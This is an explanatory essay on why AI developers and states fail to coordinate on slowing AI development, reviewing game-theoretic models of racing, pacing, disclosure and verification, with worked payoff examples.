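# Why AI developers and states fail to coordinate on safety, and when transparency helps

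## Why rivals who want safety can still fail to provide it

Coordination on AI safety means that competing AI developers, or the states behind them, try to hold development back together when none of them would do it alone. Pacing means holding development back so that safety work can keep up, and racing means developing at full speed. Some heads of leading companies say openly that they would rather pace. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

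On a separate panel at the same meeting, Hassabis wished for a slightly slower pace than he expected, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told him, "I prefer your timelines." Hassabis thought human-level AI might be five to ten years away, Amodei one or two. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. He added that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between themselves. These quotations come from the World Economic Forum's transcript. An article in the newsletter Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, also credits Amodei with saying that a slowdown "would be better for the world", and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) repeats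 this, but both the Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute the line to Hassabis. The error matters a little because the rivals Amodei cited as the obstacle to slowing down were states, chiefly China, not Hassabis's company.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh ask why coordination should be hard if each side would slow down once the other did.

### Externalities, public goods and free riding

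Rivals who want safety can fail to provide it partly because they face a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes how this could happen among AI companies. If one company cuts its spending on safety to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before but with riskier systems, and in the extreme case winning the race is barely worthwhile.

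Drug companies also value speed, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and buyers penalize them for failures. Where companies are not penalized, their failures create an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. These penalties look weaker for AI because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, developers themselves have trouble measuring it, and the damage from a large accident could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay.

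Safety also has the features of a public good, which one party can enjoy without leaving less for others (non-rival) and which nobody can stop others from enjoying (non-excludable). A stable climate is the standard example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that a developer bears the cost of its precautions alone, while the benefit spreads to everyone, including rivals who took none. When many parties free ride, taking the benefit without sharing the cost, they spend less on safety in total than they would jointly choose.

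Safety is an imperfect example of a public good. Low risk of a global accident is non-rival and non-excludable, but the computing power and specialists that safety research needs are rival and excludable. Some safety techniques also make systems more capable, which gives states a reason to keep them private. A large enough player may also find it worthwhile to supply a public good by itself. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power could do this by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests, though doing so may provoke more racing. They also warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility can let the few developers and states at the frontier avoid responsibility.

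### Two games that look alike

Whether information can help depends on what each party would do if it were sure the other would show restraint. Two games show this. In each, developers A and B choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
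| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because the winner would have to live with a dangerous system. The other payoffs stay the same.

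**Assurance game (stag hunt)**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Here, A would rather pace if B paces and race if B races. Both pacing and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

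Let p be the probability that A assigns to B pacing. Pacing is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should pace when p is above one half. At 40 per cent confidence, racing is worth 1.4 and pacing 1.2; at 60 per cent, pacing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. Credible information about B's conduct can therefore move the pair from both racing to both pacing. If A could visibly and irreversibly commit to pacing first, the problem would disappear, because B's best reply would be to pace too. But openness can also reveal that a rival is racing, and then the developer does better to race as well.

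In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is again worth 3p, but racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is larger at every value of p. A therefore does better by racing even if it knows exactly what B will do. With these numbers, the gain from racing even grows from 1 to 2 as A becomes certain that B will hold back. Letting A move first does not help either, because B would see A pause and race ahead.

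The Davos remarks don't show which game the companies are in. Transformer calls it a prisoner's dilemma, but players in either game would welcome a joint pause, because each gets 3 instead of 1 in both tables. We would therefore expect to hear Hassabis's "I think so" in both. Telling the games apart would require knowing whether a company would keep going if its rivals had already stopped and couldn't see what it was doing.

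*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that states face an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. A race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also give rivals a motive to attack before it was finished, and would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The paper concludes that the assumption motivating the race is also the best reason to avoid it. This argument can persuade only governments that accept the danger. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states race if they think losing control would do little harm compared with the benefit of winning. They face an assurance game if they expect more harm, and each pauses unprompted if they expect still more. Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium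 model of companies has a similar threshold.

Rivals may also both be better off racing than developing safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player receives a payoff of 2 in a round when both develop unsafely and 1 when both develop safely. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and a single round presents no dilemma because both players prefer joint racing to joint safety. Over the whole race, joint safety gives them a higher payoff only if the risk of disaster that each can build up exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that level, any harm falls on outsiders, who would not benefit from more trust between the racers.

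### When the game repeats

Developers interact repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose that each developer paces until it sees the other race, and then races for good. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. Pacing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Racing now is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good if δ is at least 0.5. Information about conduct does matter here, because a developer cannot punish racing it has not noticed. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the developer that races first gets 5 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71 for pacing to be as good. The time between a party's change of conduct and its rival's learning of it is the detection lag, and the longer it is, the more patience cooperation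 requires.

Repeated play does not guarantee a good outcome, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. One side can also mistake an innocent act for a defection and punish it, which is why Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness. They also caution that if AI progress is very fast, development may resemble a single play more than a repeated game. A developer who expects one breakthrough to decide everything has little reason to fear punishment afterwards.

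### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues describe the choice between pacing and racing using four payoffs: R (reward) for pacing together, T (temptation) for racing alone, P (punishment) for racing together and S (the sucker's payoff) for pacing alone. If p is the probability that its rival paces, a developer should pace when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. Each of the five quantities in this expression yields one of their five factors. The examples come from a companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

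| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies show how much they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Fraud and risk staff from different companies swap methods |
| Low exposure | S rises | The EU bars electronics made with lead solder, so a maker who complies loses little if another does not |
| Low advantage | T falls | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains nothing, because they fit few devices |
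| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up a common safety body |

The factors are not interchangeable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, raising p alone cannot make pacing the better choice. A penalty of 3 for racing while the rival paces would lower T below R and turn the game into an assurance game. If the penalty applied to anyone who raced, pacing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, yielding 3 rather than 2 if the rival paced and 0 rather than −2 if the rival raced. If S rose above P while T stayed above R, each side would pace if it expected the other to race, but race if it expected the other to pace, so more trust would make cooperation less likely. Askell and colleagues exclude such "anti-coordination" games from their claims about trust.

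Their framework also explains why close competition is dangerous, since a developer that is nearly level with a rival gains most from a small cut in safety. Differences in how companies judge the danger also do harm, because a cautious company expects a less cautious one to take the risk and so has less reason to hold back. When a company visibly shows restraint or breaches trust, it encourages others to do the same. The literature review in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes similar evidence from older laboratory experiments, from which the psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to believe that others will not defect.

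The argument so far treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, which Askell and colleagues concede is a simplification. Companies can invest more or less in safety, neglect it without meaning to, and disagree about what an agreement required of them. When the line between cooperating and racing is unclear, a company cannot easily tell whether a rival has crossed it.

### What one party can learn about another

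Three kinds of information matter for these choices. Capability information covers what a party's systems can do and how fast they are improving. Conduct information covers what the party is doing, such as whether it has paused or is following its safety framework (a developer's published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires). Hazard information is evidence that a system or a line of research is dangerous.

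The three kinds of information affect different terms of the calculation. Conduct information changes p. Hazard information changes the payoffs. A developer who convinces its rival that the prize is dangerous may cut the rival's T from 5 to 2, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where trust can produce cooperation. Capability information changes each side's estimate of its chance of winning, and news of a rival's lead might either discourage a laggard or drive it to cut corners. The three kinds can also overlap. A report that a model can help design a pathogen is a warning, but competitors also learn from it what the model can do.

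Transparency means making information about conduct, capabilities or hazards available to someone, and who receives it matters as much as what it contains. Rivals need information about each other's conduct, or assurance from someone they trust, before they can safely hold back. Governments can use information about capabilities and hazards to set rules, and an outside assessor can examine a system without revealing its secrets. The public can buy from careful companies and press for laws. In July 2026, Hassabis called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. Under a plan like that, an intermediary could learn about capabilities and hazards while rivals learned only that they should slow down. Some parties instead prefer strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving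 others unsure of their capabilities or intentions.

Disclosure is a party's own account of itself, while verification checks that account by means that do not depend on the party's word. An announcement of restraint proves little on its own, even in the assurance game, where interests seem to agree. A developer that has decided to race gets 2 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to believe it will pace, just as a sincere developer does. Both would make the same announcement. Verification faces the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets or weaknesses that a rival can use.

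### Companies inside states

AI companies compete with one another, and so do the states they operate in. In his answer at Davos, Amodei saw no way to slow down while a rival state kept up, but he was confident that he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. In the tables, two American companies that both paced would not get their payoff of 3 if a Chinese developer raced past them.

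Between states, this problem has long been called the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm as well, and all end up less safe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* traces the prisoner's-dilemma form of the security dilemma to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who stressed that no authority stands above states to enforce a bargain. Nobody can reliably fine a great power for breaking a safety rule, the way a government can fine a company.

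Companies can also undermine agreements between states, because a government may promise restraint and then fail to hold its own companies to it. Askell and colleagues observe that AI companies can generally move to another country if national rules become a burden. In the simulation exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024), races broke out between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. The purely commercial races arose especially when governments let companies act freely and ignored the risks, partly because officials were preoccupied with competition from China. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore have to bind the companies in both countries, and a pact among companies would last only as long as their governments let them keep it.

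## Formal models of racing and restraint

Formal models start with assumptions about how speed helps a rival win and how it causes harm, and derive payoffs like those in the two games above. In each model, these payoffs determine when self-interested rivals race and when they hold back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken safety. Models from 2025 and 2026 differ on how strong that pressure is and what would relieve it.

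### The number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but makes its AGI less likely to cause a disaster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

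More rivals weaken a firm's incentive to race, because a firm in a crowded field improves its odds only slightly by hurrying and has less to spend. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of the work, explains why more rivals also give each firm less to lose by cutting safety. The chance of disaster depends on how the winner balanced speed against safety, so a firm's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins. A given firm wins half the time when there are two equal firms and a tenth of the time when there are ten. Otherwise, the risk everyone faces depends on a rival's choices.

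In one formal model, AGI has a negative expected value for every firm once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school's news service, that a firm outside the race would suffer the catastrophe too, so it may as well compete for the prize. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but below the critical number of firms they can also make it safer. A firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down as well, so it has a selfish reason to make its restraint visible.

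Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite result, that danger is greatest with two rivals and that adding more makes everyone more careful. Each player in the model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice crosses an unknown threshold. A player that is stricter than the loosest one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so all players end up at the same level. Any player that then loosens further always raises the danger, however many rivals it has. But it gains less when there are more rivals, because the effect of a little extra strength on its chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This value falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.09 with ten.

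The two results differ because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. A larger field dilutes each firm's responsibility if the first firm to reach AGI settles everyone's fate, but not if any careless firm can cause the catastrophe. Polborn's result also requires players to fear the catastrophe more than they value the prize. Because the most reckless player alone determines which levels of restriction can last, a new entrant makes the race safer only if it is no more reckless than the existing firms.

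In the newest model, labs again race harder when there are more of them, at least if adding labs does not by itself add danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why a lab goes too fast: speed improves its chance at the prize, and it bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main example, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research, set to maximize the labs' joint payoff, would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing only the contest for the prize would achieve more than nine-tenths of that reduction in risk.

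Those figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap. The contest's share is smaller if it is removed second. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the main example and 44 per cent in the milder one.

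Gan also finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would under a common rule. But if every lab in the model published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Publishing these findings goes well beyond disclosing how capable a system is, because it gives rivals the means to match it. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

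### A race against a moving safety threshold

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, firms cannot restart once they stop.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot affect. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the probability of a disaster per unit of time during that period, given that none has happened yet. If the firms pause while the more capable one is above the threshold,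 the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race side by side, profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with the threshold, they grow at g(α − β). The firms discount future profits at rate r. Suppose that the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold, and that both firms start exactly on it. Per unit of current profit, the two joint paths are worth:

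- Joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With r = 0.25, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. Joint racing is worth 20 with no hazard, 10 at a hazard of 0.05, 6.67 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.2. Joint pacing is therefore worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, a hazard of 0.1 is roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster every year.

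This compares joint payoffs only. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, both sides prefer joint restraint, and they race all the same. To find out what each firm would do, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, whatever the current capabilities and safety level. They find two cutoffs:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

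The lower cutoff in the example is 0.1, the same as the break-even point. A firm that races from a tie can never fall behind, so it earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does. If that payoff is higher than the joint-pacing payoff, either firm will switch from pacing to racing.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless, and it depends on α itself. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.2. By slowing to the threshold speed, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When both firms slow, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because a slower rival takes less of its business. This difference creates the gap between the cutoffs.

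If the hazard is below 0.1, the firms only race. Between 0.1 and 0.2, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. Above 0.2, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down even against a rival that never does. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which fall to 0.04 and 0.08 if g rises to 0.8.

In the middle region, a small difference in payoffs can keep a race going. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader on the threshold slows until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival had reciprocated, both would have earned more than by racing.

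Restraint is also harder to start late. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, but only if safety is not too far behind. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.15, two tied firms will pause for at most about 1.3 units of time to let safety catch up. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth and face danger throughout the pause.

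The model assumes that firms cannot spend money to speed up safety, and that they care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Relaxing these assumptions could change these numbers. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When capabilities stay hidden

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but in practice companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them. In another version of the model, a firm's capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profit and create danger, only after a fixed lag. If one firm secretly races through a lag of L, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If both then race, the first firm keeps that lead and the extra profit until disaster strikes.

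Fudenberg and Koh prove that below the lower cutoff no lag is short enough for pacing to survive, and that above the upper cutoff pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs there is a longest lag that pacing can withstand. Their formulas give these values for the worked example, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2:

| Hazard per unit of time | Value of joint racing (joint pacing is worth 6.67) | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
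|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.00 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 5.00 | 4.1 |
| 0.18 | 4.35 | 9.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.12, both firms would gain from pacing, but a lag of 1.5 units is enough to rule it out. Visibility matters most at hazards like this one, which are just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. It makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version at every hazard and lag.

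In this model, a firm can infer its rival's conduct from the rival's capability, since a jump in capability shows that the rival has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest an evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their case for early disclosure rests entirely on deterring a secret race. In the model, a system poses no danger before its release, so the analysis omits the separate benefit of discovering that an internal system is unsafe.

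### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that, despite the title, the race can be either of the two games. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

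Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings a loss of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. When c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is 4, each prefers restraint if the other is restrained.

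A country in this model always does best to accelerate if its rival does, however large the cost of disaster, c, becomes. One accelerating country is enough to impose the full cost on both, so a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their result. Under this assumption, fear of disaster can make an agreement stable but can never make a country stop on its own, which is why they put so much weight on verification.

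The model can also include the ordinary returns that countries earn from AI in each round until AGI arrives. These returns can make cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 1 and the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, restraint holds if it earns at least 0.16 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn at least 1.4 more. Countries that believe AGI is close therefore have less reason to cooperate.

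Roussel and colleagues change what a lone pause achieves, so in their model each state pauses unprompted under some conditions. The danger depends on the winner's own caution. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. Pausing slows a state, but it can still win.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the model gives two thresholds. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that pauses alone still wins about 18 per cent of the time, which cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent. If the potential harm is great enough, that reduction is worth a probable defeat.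 If a paused state could never win, its pause would not reduce the risk, so neither state would pause alone, however great the harm. A real moratorium, in which a state stopped work altogether, seems closer to that case.

Unequal states can also face what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Assurance does not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain the leader would pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI summits of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit of winning.

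Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference at all. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be its value, S the loser's share of that value, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deployment. The payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
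- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. If π is 0.9, I is 10 and the loser gets nothing, each player wants to deploy first once the prize V exceeds 11, whether the catastrophe's damage D is 1,000 or 10,000. Yet deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 122 when D is 1,000, or 1,122 when D is 10,000. Tan calls the range between 11 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". Increasing D widens the region without deterring either player. Sharing the prize would be a better deterrent, because a player whose rival is bound to give it half the value has no reason to go first.

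D cancels only because Tan assumes that when one player waits, the other deploys at once and just as unsafely. Tan defends this assumption by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model describes a race already under way. But in that model, the probability of safety rises with research time, so if one player's waiting delayed deployment even slightly, it would make catastrophe less likely and D would no longer cancel. Fudenberg and Koh also assume a disaster that ruins both sides, but they find restraint in equilibrium because a firm that slows down can induce its rival to do the same.

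These assumptions determine how evidence of danger affects the race. According to Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, convincing evidence can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Tan expects even a limited AI disaster to leave the race unchanged. Evidence of danger could even speed up the race if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. The worse each player believes a catastrophe would be, the more it then gains by deploying first. The added value is D, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the player's estimates of its own chance of deploying safely and its rival's. If D is 1,000 and a player puts these chances at 90 and 80 per cent, deploying first is worth an extra 100 to that player.

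## Formal models of what rivals know about each other

Theorists disagree about whether rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (technical report 2013, article 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can avoid an endless race if each learns quickly that the other has stopped.

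### Knowing how close the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more capability matters relative to safety in determining which team wins.

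Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. What they do depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** Each team expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005, but it would also add 0.005 to the chance of disaster, because the cut does harm in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. Neither team gains by cutting, so both choose full safety.
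- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one has to gamble. In equilibrium, each sets its safety at half its capability.
- **Everyone knows every capability.** The leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so it sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of building an AI that works.

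If the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, there is no risk of disaster when neither team knows either capability. When each knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25 per cent. When both know both capabilities, the lead of 0.2 permits a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.4, full knowledge would eliminate the risk, because the leader could choose full safety and still win.

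Full knowledge therefore helps when teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas average over all the capabilities that teams might have, and give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
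| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row fits their main finding. In the second, adding three teams does far more harm than any change in what the teams know. The third row reverses the order of the last two conditions. When enmity is halved, a leader can maintain twice as much safety with the same lead, because its rival has less to gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge can be safer when enmity and µ are low, although they state without qualification in their abstract that information increases the risk.

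Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous condition in this model, but it is hard to turn into a policy. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer that regularly tests its own systems is no longer that ignorant, so its practical choice is whether to let rivals see the results.

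### When luck also decides the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalize the model to allow for luck. Two states compete, and each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with this probability:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

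Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Decisiveness matters most when two states know that they are evenly matched. With full enmity, the payoffs in the model imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is 2 or less. The risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 67 per cent at m = 6 and 90 per cent at m = 20. When luck largely decides the winner, a state gains little by cutting corners, even against an equal.

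A state that knows only its own capability cannot tell whether its rival is close, so it adjusts its safety less as m changes. As m falls, luck also lets weak states win more often, and weak states take the largest risks when capabilities are private. Public knowledge therefore becomes safer relative to private knowledge as m falls. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below.

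Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about openness, then, because they assume that the better performer always wins. Even under that assumption, public knowledge can be safer, as in the third row of the table. In a decisive race, openness about capabilities is dangerous only if enmity is high enough and skill matters enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and its scientists had become secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer early in a race and private knowledge safer near the end.

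The advice for AI therefore depends on how close the race is to its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away. If the timelines that Hassabis and Amodei gave at Davos are right, secrecy would become the better policy much sooner under the Emery-Xu model, provided that a small lead would decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to measure how decisive a lead would be.

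The model also allows the loser's carelessness to cause harm, for example because both states run dangerous tests during the race. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is total, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each may invest only half as much in safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. A state gains nothing from its own precautions when its rival wins, so it takes fewer of them.

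Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with past races, which give the model mixed support. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits it well. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet Union publicly showed its lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The missile race fits less well. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in 1957, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Yet learning that it was well ahead did not stop the United States from building more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

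### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

In the models above, each rival chooses its safety level once, so it cannot reward another's restraint with its own. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival advances. The chance of disaster depends on the more advanced firm, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

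Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. To find how far the race can go, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that expects its rival to stay at its current level. This is the most optimistic view a firm could take, because all further progress would put it ahead. Even this firm would stop once the hazard exceeded the rate at which progress raised its profits.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that in equilibrium neither firm continues past that point. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and no longer gains by continuing alone. Each firm therefore knows that stopping will end the race, and both prefer ending it to continuing together. The race also cannot end before the point where a monopolist would stop.

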